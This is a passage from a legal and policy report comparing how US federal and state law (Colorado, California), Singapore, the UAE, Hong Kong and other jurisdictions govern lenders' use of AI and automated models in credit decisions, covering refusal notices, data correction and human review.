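Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew Circular 2022-03 on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists Circular 2023-03 in the same batch. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, the bureau decided that the listed guidance "should not be enforced or otherwise relied upon by the Bureau" while it reviewed the documents.

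The withdrawal has limited effect because the circulars interpreted Regulation B and did not amend it. The regulation still requires specific and principal reasons, with no exception for models that are hard to explain. A court could reach the CFPB's old conclusions from the text alone. But the federal regulator is now less likely to insist on those conclusions, and lenders have some room to argue that a ticked box on an official form is specific enough. A bank would be unwise to rely on that argument in its notices, since borrowers and state attorneys general can also bring cases.

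The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026 but left the notice requirements unchanged, including the 30-day limit and the standard for the reasons given. The main change removed the "effects test", under which a lender could break ECOA by using, without a good business reason, a neutral-looking criterion that disproportionately excluded a protected group. The amendments also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

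The reasons a lender gives help an applicant spot a criterion that may be excluding people like her. After the amendment, spotting one is less useful to her under federal law unless she can show that the lender treated her differently on purpose, though state law may still help.

### Federal guidance on models

Bank supervisors are concerned instead with whether a bank's models could lose it money. SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was the main American document on this until 17 April 2026, when the three federal agencies that supervise banks replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. SR 26-2 also replaced a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, and the OCC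 rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring at the same time.

The agencies describe many familiar practices, including testing a model before use, comparing its predictions with what happened, monitoring it, keeping an inventory of models and validating products bought from vendors. They also describe "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent of the developers and influential enough to get things changed. How much of this a bank does should depend on how much it relies on the model and what it uses the model for.

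SR 26-2 has much less legal force than its length suggests. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank might still need it if its models are unusually numerous or complex. Even for the largest banks, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, supervisors can still act when poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, but they would have to identify that violation or practice, not just a departure from the guidance. This makes SR 26-2 weaker than the British equivalent, SS1/23, which also has limited scope but does set expectations for the banks it covers.

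SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because both are new and changing quickly. It covers other AI models and traditional statistical models, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. In the nurse's application, it would cover the scoring model and probably the model that estimated her income, but not the rule that applicants must be adults. It would also exclude a language model that wrote a credit memo about a company. The agencies leave each bank to choose controls for excluded tools through its own risk management.

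The agencies knew the guidance left a gap. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Such a request collects opinions and evidence from the industry but sets no expectations, so a bank that already uses a language model to draft credit memos cannot treat the announcement as a standard.

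SR 26-2 also doesn't discuss staff overriding a model's result in an individual case. It mentions overlays and adjustments, but those change a model's output across many cases. The 2011 guidance did discuss overrides, and treated a high override rate as a possible sign that the model needed rebuilding. Banks can still track overrides for that purpose, and have good reason to, but the current interagency guidance on models no longer recommends it.

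### Which decisions Colorado's act covers

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American statute on AI in important decisions, then replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, became law in May 2026 and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers seven areas, including employment, housing, insurance and "a financial or lending service".

The act defines automated decision-making technology broadly enough to include almost any software that turns personal data into a score, prediction or recommendation about someone. But the technology must "materially influence" a consequential decision to be covered. This means the output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Trivial and clerical uses do not count.

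An automatic refusal at 590 clearly meets this definition. A system that only summarises an applicant's file for an underwriter does not, as long as it produces no score or recommendation that influences the result. The act also excludes fraud prevention, identity checks and money-laundering controls, so it would not cover the fraud check that could have ended the nurse's application early. The EU's AI Act also excludes that check from its high-risk category.

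When an underwriter reads the file, looks at the score and agrees with it, it is hard to tell whether the score affected the outcome or the underwriter would have refused anyway. The act lets the state's attorney general settle this by rule, and an interim draft was issued on 6 October 2026. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written by Crenshaw (2026) for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, describes the draft. It presumes that an output was a material influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the decision. The lender can rebut this presumption with evidence, such as proof that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

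Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained underwriter who reaches the same conclusion as an accurate model, but on separate grounds, will trigger it every time, so a bank gains less from having people review cases properly. The objection has some merit, but dropping the presumption would be worse, because a bank could then describe every confirmed recommendation as independent human judgement and no outsider could show otherwise. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the bank, which holds the records. A bank whose underwriters write down what they looked at should usually be able to meet that burden, and if it fails, the only consequence is that the act's duties apply.

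### What a Colorado lender must tell people

The lender's first duty is to tell the consumer clearly, before using a covered tool, that it will use one and how to learn more. A prominent public notice near the point of application is enough, so a link on the loan page would probably qualify.

More follows if the outcome is bad for the consumer. That includes a refusal, and also a price so much worse than similar customers get that it is likely to limit access to the loan. Within 30 days of the decision the lender must provide:

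- a plain-language description of the decision and of the part the tool played in it
- a simple way to ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of the consumer's rights to correction and human review.

The act does not list reasons among these items, but the attorney general's first draft rules, dated 11 August, would add them. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the notice to state the principal reasons specifically, disclose any score that was among them, and identify inferences the lender drew about the person. A lender that cannot explain how its tool influenced the decision would be in breach, which is close to the position the CFPB abandoned in 2025.

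Lenders do not need to send a second letter to comply with Colorado's act. The notice they already send under ECOA and, where it applies, the FCRA satisfies the act if it also contains what the act requires. The same letter can include a brief statement that the lender used a covered tool. The August draft seems slightly less strict than the statute, because it would accept a federal notice that adds the instructions and the explanation of rights, without separately requiring the description of the tool's role.

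However, federal notices do not cover every decision. In one example from the August draft, a bank's system decides to send a customer's overdue card debt to collections, and the bank sends no ECOA notice. The bank would then have to give her a full Colorado disclosure.

Lenders doubt they can be ready by the effective date. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, told the attorney general that businesses might have two months or less between the final rules and that date. Even adding a Colorado page to an existing federal notice means changing loan systems, coordinating with outside suppliers and training staff. The complaint about the rules is fair, but the statute has been public since May, and a lender could have drafted most of the notice from its text.

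### Correction and human review in Colorado

After an adverse outcome, the consumer can ask how to correct wrong personal data that the lender used, but she cannot demand correction of opinions, predictions or scores. The nurse could not directly dispute her score of 590, but she could point out that two payments recorded as gifts were salary. A bank could argue that her estimated monthly income is a fact or that it is a prediction, but it would not need to settle this if it corrected the payments and ran the application again.

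She can also ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The lender must designate a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained, consider available primary evidence that is relevant, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its limits, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the result. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor the EU's credit directive describes a competent reviewer as fully.

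The qualifier about commercial reasonableness could greatly weaken the review requirement. A lender that refuses thousands of small applications a week will be tempted to say that it cannot afford to review each one again. The August draft would make the lender prove this with specific evidence. Relevant factors would include the harm to the consumer, the cost of the review and the lender's size. The draft would presume that review is reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, but its examples concern housing, so a refused personal loan may not qualify.

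Another example in that draft shows how limited human review might be. A shopper applies for a store's credit card at the till, an automated tool refuses her, and she asks for human review. The reviewer checks that the tool worked as intended, sees that her credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the act's definition, under which a reviewer considers primary evidence and does not default to the tool's output. A tool can work as intended and still misjudge an applicant, and this kind of check could miss that. If the final rules keep the example, banks will probably take it as permission to do only a quick technical check whenever the customer has not identified a specific error.

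Under the August draft, the reviewer should not, where feasible, be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. The lender could not use automated tools in the review, and would have 45 days to finish it and send reasons specific to the evidence. Crenshaw complains that the October version is still more prescriptive than the statute, which leaves the method largely to the lender.

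The October draft would also let consumers who request their data obtain the score or recommendation itself. The Chamber of Commerce warns that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a model. This warning is weak for bureau scores, since the FCRA already makes lenders disclose those after a refusal, and the act does not cover fraud prevention. It is stronger for a lender's own scores, though a single customer's score would reveal very little about the model.

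### Whether Colorado exempts banks

Banks have no general exemption. The 2024 act would have treated a bank as compliant if its supervisors already examined it under sufficiently similar rules on AI. Its replacement has no such provision for banks, although it treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the replacement with California's rules and points out that it doesn't exempt small lenders either. Loans to companies are largely outside the replacement because it protects individuals.

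It is less certain whether the act's right to correct data applies to banks. That right has to be consistent with Colorado's privacy statute, which exempts financial institutions subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. For corrections, the 2026 act sets aside three of the privacy statute's exceptions, but not the one for financial institutions. A bank might therefore argue that it does not have to correct data. That argument would not affect the requirements for notices or human review, and nothing in the attorney general's drafts, which use banks as examples throughout, suggests that the office would accept it.

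### Penalties, rulemaking and the xAI lawsuit

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a refused borrower gains no new right to sue. A violation is a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Before suing, the attorney general must give the lender notice and 60 days to fix the problem, if a fix seems possible. This requirement doesn't apply to knowing or repeated violations, and it expires at the start of 2030. For at least three years after each decision, lenders must keep records that show they complied.

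Colorado's attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, the day they are due to take effect. The attorney general's office set a public hearing for 26 October in its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Banks and other businesses asked for more time at the hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while EPIC, a privacy group, joined consumer organisations in asking for stronger rules. The attorney general's office has offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that such a statement is not binding and asked for a twelve-month delay instead.

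In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 act in court. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was suspended as a result. It is unclear how far the suspension protects companies under the replacement act, which drops the 2024 act's duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination and instead requires notices, correction and review. The attorney general's promise of discretion also suggests that the office expects to enforce the new act from January. A lender that skipped its preparations because of the lawsuit would be taking a considerable risk.

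### California's rules and their gap for financial data

California's rules come from regulations under its general privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act. As written, they give people more protection than Colorado's do. Zweifel-Keegan describes a detailed pre-use notice and a right to learn how the system produced its output. The business must also choose between letting people opt out of the automated process and letting them appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

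California's rules are much narrower in scope than Colorado's. The technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that the business decides without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If an underwriter met these conditions in the nurse's case, the bank would fall outside California's rules, though Colorado's might still apply.

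The larger limit for banks is that the privacy statute does not apply to personal data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That includes nearly everything a bank collects when someone applies for a personal loan, a credit card or a mortgage. Another exemption covers much of the data that credit bureaus supply. A typical automated loan refusal in California will therefore not trigger the regulations, even though they list lending among the significant decisions they govern.

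However, the exemption covers the data, not the bank. Gramm-Leach-Bliley protects people who seek financial products for personal, family or household purposes, so California's rules may apply to data from a sole trader's application for a business loan and to data about people who apply for jobs at the bank. A bank that treats the whole regulation as inapplicable could miss both. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado publishes draft ADMT regulations* (2026) concluded that Colorado's rules will drive policy more generally because they cover data that California's exclude. That seems right for consumer lending.

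### The Earnest settlement

States can act against lenders over their use of AI under existing laws. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans, under fair lending laws and the state's consumer protection law.

The attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate of borrowers from each applicant's college. This worked against Black and Hispanic applicants, who were more likely to have attended colleges with high default rates. The attorney general also alleged that the company automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, did not adequately test its models for unfair effects, and did not give accurate reasons in some refusal notices. Earnest agreed to pay, to test its models and to set up written governance for them. No court ruled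 on the allegations.

The settlement sets no precedent, but it shows what states can still enforce after the federal retreat. Nine months later, the CFPB removed claims based on the effects of a neutral factor from Regulation B, but Massachusetts can still pursue them under its own law. The complaint about inaccurate reasons did not depend on the CFPB's circulars, which were no longer in effect. A lender that relaxed its testing or notices because of the federal changes would still be exposed in any state with similar laws and an attorney general willing to use them.

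### Whether federal law should override the states

Lenders and the federal government have both argued that a national rule should replace state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and cited Colorado's 2024 act as an example of a problematic law. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with existing federal law.

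The practical argument for pre-emption is that differing state rules raise banks' costs. A bank that lends in fifty states normally uses one scoring model and one set of letters. If each state defines a covered tool differently, as Colorado and California already do, the bank must either track every definition or apply the strictest one everywhere. Large banks can absorb the cost more easily than small ones, so differing rules could reduce competition. Supporters also argue that for decades borrowers have received reasons for credit decisions under ECOA and the FCRA, and that additional notices will mostly make the letters longer.

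Opponents of pre-emption can answer that little federal law exists to replace the state rules, so people would lose protections unless a new federal duty required disclosure of AI or review of refusals. The cost argument is also weaker for credit than for most industries, because Colorado lets lenders add the state disclosure to the federal notice. Human review is the expensive part, but the act already allows for what is commercially reasonable.

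ECOA overrides inconsistent state laws, except those that protect applicants more. The FCRA is stricter and bars states from imposing requirements on the subject matter of its adverse action notices. A lender could argue that this bar covers Colorado's disclosure whenever a credit bureau report contributed to the refusal. The state could reply that its notice concerns the automated tool, which the federal notice does not address.

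National banks can also argue that Colorado's rules don't apply to them, because federal banking law overrides state consumer finance laws that prevent or significantly interfere with a national bank's powers. A duty to send a notice has a fair chance of surviving this argument, since it does not stop the bank from making or refusing any loan. A duty to reconsider refusals interferes more, although the bank remains free to refuse again. If national banks won on human review, Colorado's requirement would still bind state-licensed lenders, so an applicant's right to a review would depend on whether her lender had a national or a state charter.

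## The rules in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and other countries

Financial supervisors in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Hong Kong have issued guidance for banks that use AI. Because it is only guidance, a rejected applicant cannot sue a bank for ignoring it. Quebec, South Korea and Brazil have instead put rights against automated decisions into their privacy statutes, though these rights mostly cover decisions made without human involvement.

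### Singapore's principles of 2018

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published fourteen principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) in 2018. They apply to decisions that a firm makes with AI or data analytics, whether or not an employee also takes part.

Five of the principles concern what the customer hears and what she can do about it. A firm should:

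- disclose its use of AI in its general communications with customers
- explain, if a customer asks, which data it used about her and how they affected the decision
- explain, if she asks, what consequences the decision may have for her
- give her a channel to enquire, appeal and request a review
- take account of verified additional information she supplies for that review.

The last of these principles would have helped the nurse whose salary payments a model misread. She could have sent the bank her payslips, and it should then have considered them. But she would first have had to ask for an explanation, because the principles do not call for reasons in the refusal letter. They also do not specify whether a person has to carry out the review.

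FEAT is voluntary. Singapore's privacy law lets people see and correct their personal data, with exceptions, but it gives them no right to contest an automated decision. An applicant whose bank ignored her appeal would therefore have little to rely on in court.

### What the 2026 guidelines add

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its Guidelines on AI Risk Management, which cover every financial institution in Singapore and every kind of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four key expectations: institutions should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all this in proportion to the risk.

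None of the four is about what to tell a refused applicant. The draft that MAS published in November 2025 included transparency, explanation and human oversight among its "life cycle controls", the checks a bank applies to a system from design to retirement. Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, a law firm's note on that draft, lists unexplained decisions about customers and over-reliance on automated outputs among MAS's concerns. The firm expected MAS to set stricter standards of explanation, fairness, testing and human oversight for AI used in credit decisions than for most other uses.

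Under the draft, each institution would decide which uses of AI need the stricter controls by keeping an inventory of them and rating each one on impact, complexity and reliance. The model that scored the nurse at 590 would rate high on impact because its score can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan. It would also rate high on reliance if the lender refuses nearly everyone below the cut-off, the same fact that decided the SCHUFA case in Europe.

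MAS meant the guidelines to complement FEAT, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in its summary of the draft, also titled *Singapore*. FEAT describes what the customer should receive, and the guidelines describe the committees, inventories, tests and staff that a bank needs to provide it. FEAT is still more useful to someone writing a refusal letter, while the guidelines are more useful for deciding who in the bank is responsible for that letter.

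Both documents are supervisory guidance, though MAS can consider a bank's departure from its guidelines when it assesses the bank's risk. Linklaters, another law firm, judged in *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* that the draft was generally less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but still detailed enough to require major compliance work.

### The dates, and what the industry asked for

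The clearest change from the draft is the timetable. MAS had proposed a single twelve-month transition period. Under the final version, institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, as Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The first phase covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers life cycle controls and staff capability, according to *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of regulation.

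A bank can therefore spend the first phase on its board, its policies and its inventory of AI tools. This order makes sense, since a bank cannot control tools it has not found, but it leaves the controls that affect customers most directly until last. Until October 2028, an applicant in Singapore who wants an explanation will depend mainly on principles that MAS wrote in 2018.

The phasing matches a request from the industry. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, did not object to twelve months as long as MAS supplied checklists and templates, but recommended a longer or phased timetable for the harder parts. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes a toolkit with case studies that MAS published in March 2026.

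ASIFMA had less success on scope. It argued that the draft could impose full AI governance on internal tools that have little effect on anyone, and it wanted the term "third-party AI" to cover only products that an institution buys, not AI that suppliers use in their own work. MAS still applied the final guidelines to all AI and relied on proportionality to limit the burden. ASIFMA's concern about suppliers is reasonable, because a bank can hardly test a model that a law firm or a courier runs on its own computers. Its concern about internal tools is weaker, because a tool that only staff see, such as one that summarises a borrower's accounts, can still mislead a credit committee.

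Most ASIFMA members also opposed using complexity as a main measure of risk, because a simple model can seriously harm customers while a complicated internal tool may do them no harm. They are right about simple models, since a bank can use a scorecard with a dozen factors to refuse thousands of people a week. But the draft also counted impact and reliance, so that scorecard would probably have been rated high risk anyway. The burden of counting complexity falls on complicated tools that do little harm, which ASIFMA's members would like to adopt quickly.

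The association also asked when MAS expected a bank to have the draft's "kill switches", which disable a system at once, and when it would be enough to slow the system down or route cases elsewhere. For a fault like the payroll company's changed references, rerouting would often be better, because the bank could send the affected applicants to underwriters and keep lending to everyone else.

ASIFMA asked MAS to clarify what an institution must tell customers when it uses AI in dealing with them, whether it must mention particular model features or data, and what form a channel for redress should take. FEAT partly covers these points, since it deals with the data used, their effect on the decision and a way to appeal. But it sets no format, deadline or minimum content, so two banks could both follow it and send customers very different letters.

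Tan reported that MAS will consult in 2027 on possible further guidance for AI agents. MAS had already proposed a framework of safeguards for agents in July, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026).

### The United Arab Emirates

The Central Bank of the UAE issued guidance on AI in 2026 for the financial institutions it licenses. The central bank expects them to tell customers in both Arabic and English about their use of AI, explain outcomes, give customers a way to challenge those outcomes and, where appropriate, let customers opt out.

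The language requirement matters because most UAE residents are foreign nationals, and many of them do not read Arabic. It also creates translation work that a bank could easily overlook, because vendors often write reason codes in English and a literal translation may be vague or misleading. An applicant who reads in Arabic only that her finances were unsuitable gets a worse explanation than one who reads in English that her income was too low for the amount she requested.

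The phrase "where appropriate" gives banks much discretion over when to let customers opt out. If the nurse opted out of AI scoring, an underwriter would have to assess her application from the documents, which might cost more than the bank could earn on a small loan. Opting out of fraud checks would defeat their purpose, because fraudsters would opt out. An opt-out is easiest to offer for a chatbot, because the bank can transfer the customer to an employee. A bank that offered an opt-out only for its chatbot could argue that it had followed the guidance, although customers still could not opt out of AI in the decisions that matter most to them.

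The guidance also describes three models of human oversight, which differ in how closely a person is involved. Each suits a different kind of banking work.

Practitioners usually call the three levels of human involvement human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision before it takes effect, as when an underwriter reads every referred loan application and then accepts or refuses it. With a human on the loop, the system acts first, while a person watches and can step in. A bank might let a fraud model block card payments within milliseconds and have an analyst review the alerts and release genuine payments. With a human out of the loop, the system handles individual cases alone, and people set its limits beforehand and check its results afterwards. Sorting current-account transactions into categories is a likely example.

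A bank choosing among these kinds of oversight has to consider how each output will be used next. The nurse's application went wrong at the transaction-sorting step, which looks harmless enough for the most distant kind of oversight. The bank could keep the sorting automatic but require a person to check the result whenever it produces an income far below the one the applicant stated.

UAE customers have few rights to back up these expectations. The federal data protection law of 2021 lets people object to automated decisions with serious effects, but it excludes banking and credit data that other legislation already governs. A customer can complain to her bank and then to Sanadak, the country's ombudsman for banking and insurance. The rules differ in the two financial free zones, in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, which have their own regulators and data protection laws.

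### Hong Kong's circular on generative AI

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, dealt with opting out more fully. Its circular of 19 August 2024 covers banks' use of generative AI with customers. The circular builds on principles from 2019 for AI and big data analytics in general, and both documents use the same four headings: governance and accountability, fairness, transparency and disclosure, and data privacy.

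Under the 2024 circular, a bank should tell customers that it uses generative AI and explain the model's purpose and limitations. In the early stage of customer-facing use, a person should keep control of decisions so that the model's output is accurate and not misleading.

As far as practicable, the bank should also let customers opt out of generative AI and ask for human intervention in decisions the AI generates. If an opt-out is not possible, the bank should give them a channel to request a review. For example, if a chatbot rejects a borrower's request to postpone a repayment and the bank gave her no option to deal with an employee instead, she should at least be able to ask for a review of that decision.

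European law mostly lets applicants contest an automated refusal only after it has happened. The chance to opt out beforehand is more useful to people who expect the system to assess them wrongly, perhaps because they have an unusual employment history, than to people who learn of the problem only when they are refused.

The 2024 circular does not cover most credit scores, because the models that produce them make predictions rather than generate text. Those models fall under the 2019 principles, under which a bank should make clear beforehand that AI powers a service and give customers a way to ask about decisions and request reviews. The principles do not include the same opt-out, so a Hong Kong applicant may find it easier to avoid a chatbot than a scoring model, even though the scoring model matters more to her.

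As in Singapore, these are a supervisor's expectations. The HKMA can press a bank to change its practices, but it cannot order the bank to compensate a customer.

### India, Canada, Australia, South Korea and Brazil

Rules in other countries take more varied forms. In India, a committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) produced a framework for responsible AI in August 2025. In Canada, the federal banking supervisor, OSFI, has written Guideline E-23 on model risk, and Quebec's privacy act for private businesses has a section on automated decisions. Australia amended its Privacy Act in 2024. South Korea has a Personal Information Protection Act and an AI Basic Act, and Brazil has a general data protection law, the LGPD.

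| Instrument | Trigger | Disclosure | Human review | Legal force | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: RBI committee's framework | Use of AI by institutions the RBI regulates | Recommends transparency towards customers | Recommends accessible ways to seek redress | Recommendations only | Published August 2025, with no compliance date |
| Canada: Guideline E-23 | Use of models, including AI, by federally regulated institutions | No specific notice to customers | No customer right | Supervisory guidance | 1 May 2027 |
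| Quebec: private-sector privacy act | Decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal information | Notice by the time of the decision; on request, the data used, the reasons and the main factors | Chance to put observations to an employee who can review the decision | Statute | 22 September 2023 |
| Australia: Privacy Act | A program makes a decision that could significantly affect someone, or does something substantially and directly related to making it | Privacy policy lists the kinds of data and decisions | None | Statute | 10 December 2026 |
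| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act | Fully automated decision | Published criteria and procedures; explanation on request | Right to refuse a decision with serious effects, with exceptions | Statute | 15 March 2024 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Product or service based on high-impact AI, which includes loan screening | Advance notice to users | Operator must provide human oversight; no individual right | Statute, with an initial grace period for fines | 22 January 2026 |
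| Brazil: LGPD | Decision based solely on automated processing that affects a person's interests, including credit profiling | On request, the criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets | Right to a review, not necessarily by a person | Statute | September 2020 |

Quebec gives a refused applicant the most complete set of rights in the table. She is told that the decision was automated, and she can ask why, have her data corrected, and talk to someone who can review the decision. But Canada's large banks fall under federal privacy law, and whether Quebec's act also binds them is disputed. The act more clearly covers lenders that the province regulates, such as its financial cooperatives. A customer of a large bank may have only Guideline E-23, which is about the bank's models and gives customers no rights to invoke.

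Australia's rule covers many decisions but requires little disclosure. It can apply to a score that an underwriter relies on because, as under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, the program need not make the decision itself. But the bank only has to describe the kinds of data and decisions in its privacy policy. The nurse would learn that the bank uses transaction data to decide on loans, but nothing about her own refusal.

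In South Korea, people can refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects them, and the organisation must then set it aside or process the case again with a person involved. They lose this right if the decision rests on their consent, a contract or another law, which a lender can often show, but they can still ask for an explanation and have their views considered. A separate statute on credit information lets borrowers ask about an automated credit evaluation, submit favourable information, have incorrect inputs fixed and ask for a new calculation.

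The original 2018 text of Brazil's law required a human reviewer. A later measure removed the requirement, and when Congress tried to restore it in 2019, the president vetoed the change. A Brazilian lender can therefore answer a request for review by running the application through a second program. This might catch a data error if the applicant has corrected the data first, but it is unlikely to help an applicant whose permanent contract neither program takes into account.

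### A right to enforce or an expectation to examine

Suppose the same model instantly refuses a nurse a loan at a financial cooperative in Montreal and at a bank in Singapore. In Montreal, she can demand the main factors behind the decision and a chance to put her case to an employee. If the lender ignores her, she can complain to the province's privacy regulator, which can impose penalties. In Singapore, she can make the same requests under FEAT, and a well-run bank will grant them. If hers does not, she can tell MAS, which may take it up with the bank as a risk management issue but does not have to decide whether she should have had an explanation.

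That difference is large for her but smaller for customers as a group. Few people pursue a refused loan of a few thousand pounds through a regulator or a court, so a right can exist for years without changing how a lender behaves. A supervisor can look at all of a bank's refusals at once. An examiner checking how a bank monitors its models would have a fair chance of finding a fault like the payroll one, and hundreds of applicants might benefit without having complained. But this depends on the supervisor's priorities. A supervisor worried mainly about the bank's losses will look less closely at mistaken refusals than at loans the bank should not have made.

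Quebec's section and Brazil's apply only when no person really took part in the decision, while Singapore's guidelines apply to any use of AI, including an underwriter's screen or a credit memo drafted by a language model. If an underwriter in Montreal had signed the refusal after a quick look, the nurse could use her rights only after showing that the underwriter had not really taken part.

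## Working out which duties a tool triggers

In Quebec, a refused applicant can lose her rights if an underwriter signs the decision, but under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive the signature makes no difference. A bank therefore cannot sort its AI tools only by whether a person takes part. It has to ask several questions about each use of each tool, because the same scoring model may refuse credit card applications automatically but only inform a person's decision on mortgages.

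### Six questions in order

1. Does the output concern an identifiable person?
2. Does it decide the outcome, influence it or merely inform someone?
3. Does the outcome have a legal or similarly significant effect on that person?
4. Is a human involved in a way that counts?
5. Where is the customer?
6. Who supplied the model?

The question of whether an employee approves every decision comes fourth because the answer changes the result under only some of the laws. Banks may be tempted to start with it, since employee approval sounds like a complete answer.

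A credit score concerns a particular person and a forecast of branch visits does not, but small businesses are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count sole traders as natural persons, whom the AI Act's entry on credit scoring protects. But the guidelines also give the example of a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data, and they put that system outside the entry. This distinction seems hard to apply to a plumber who pays for his van and his groceries from one account. If personal and business data overlap, it is safer to treat the output as concerning a person. A tool whose output does not concern a person can still trigger duties, because American lenders owe reasons to companies too and Singapore's guidelines cover every use of AI.

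The second question is easy for a scoring model, which either decides or recommends. It is harder for many generative tools, where the difference between influencing a decision and informing it is small. In the Commission's draft, a system that summarises medical reports for a benefits official can avoid being classed as high-risk if the official must still review the relevant information, but a system that recommends an outcome cannot. The Colorado General Assembly made a similar distinction for tools that summarise or organise information.

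A summary that reports "salary received in eleven of twelve months" only organises the applicant's file, but adding "income appears unstable" makes it an evaluation of the applicant. The AI Act's exemptions also do not cover any listed system that profiles people. Profiling includes evaluating their economic situation, so few tools that analyse an applicant's finances will be exempt.

The bank also has to trace each output to its final use. The model that sorted the nurse's payments into categories looks clerical on its own, but its output was used to estimate her income, which in turn affected her score. When several components jointly influence a decision, the Commission treats them as one system, so a provider cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting a credit model into parts that look harmless.

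Refused credit and a frozen account will usually count as significant effects. When a decision affects some customers much more than others, the ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone unless the organisation can reliably tell the two groups apart. The AI Act instead asks whether the credit gives access to an essential service. The Commission's draft leaves out premium credit cards and leisure or travel loans. The nurse's £8,000 loan would still be covered even if she wanted it for a long holiday, because the provider would have to show that it intended the system solely for non-essential services, and it could not show that for a general personal-loan model.

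The bank should base its answer to the fourth question on what staff actually do, whatever the procedure manual says. In the ICO's example, a human resources manager reviews data from a clocking-in system and then decides whether to warn an employee about lateness. The manager's role counts as meaningful involvement, even though the system flagged the lateness.

The duties that apply can depend on where the bank operates as well as where the customer lives, so the customer's home address may not be enough to determine them. The GDPR covers banks established in the EU, wherever their customers live, and banks elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU. Colorado's act protects the state's residents and anyone else whom a company doing business in Colorado evaluates for an opportunity there.

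Who supplies a tool mostly affects who does the work, and rarely frees the bank from its duties to customers. Singapore's regulator holds financial firms accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Colorado will require developers to give lenders documentation on a tool's intended uses, known limitations and training data, along with instructions for human review. Developers must also tell a lender if they withhold information it needs for its notices.

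Suppliers of general-purpose models often disclaim responsibility for sensitive uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the Commission's draft to mean that a provider that markets its product for a wide range of uses may not escape high-risk status by excluding sensitive ones in its terms of service. Colorado gives such terms more weight. It excludes a conversational tool if an acceptable use policy forbids using its content in important decisions and nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for such decisions. A bank that configured a chatbot to recommend refusals would lose that exclusion.

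### Five triggers compared

The laws in the earlier sections use five main tests, and each directs the bank to a different fact.

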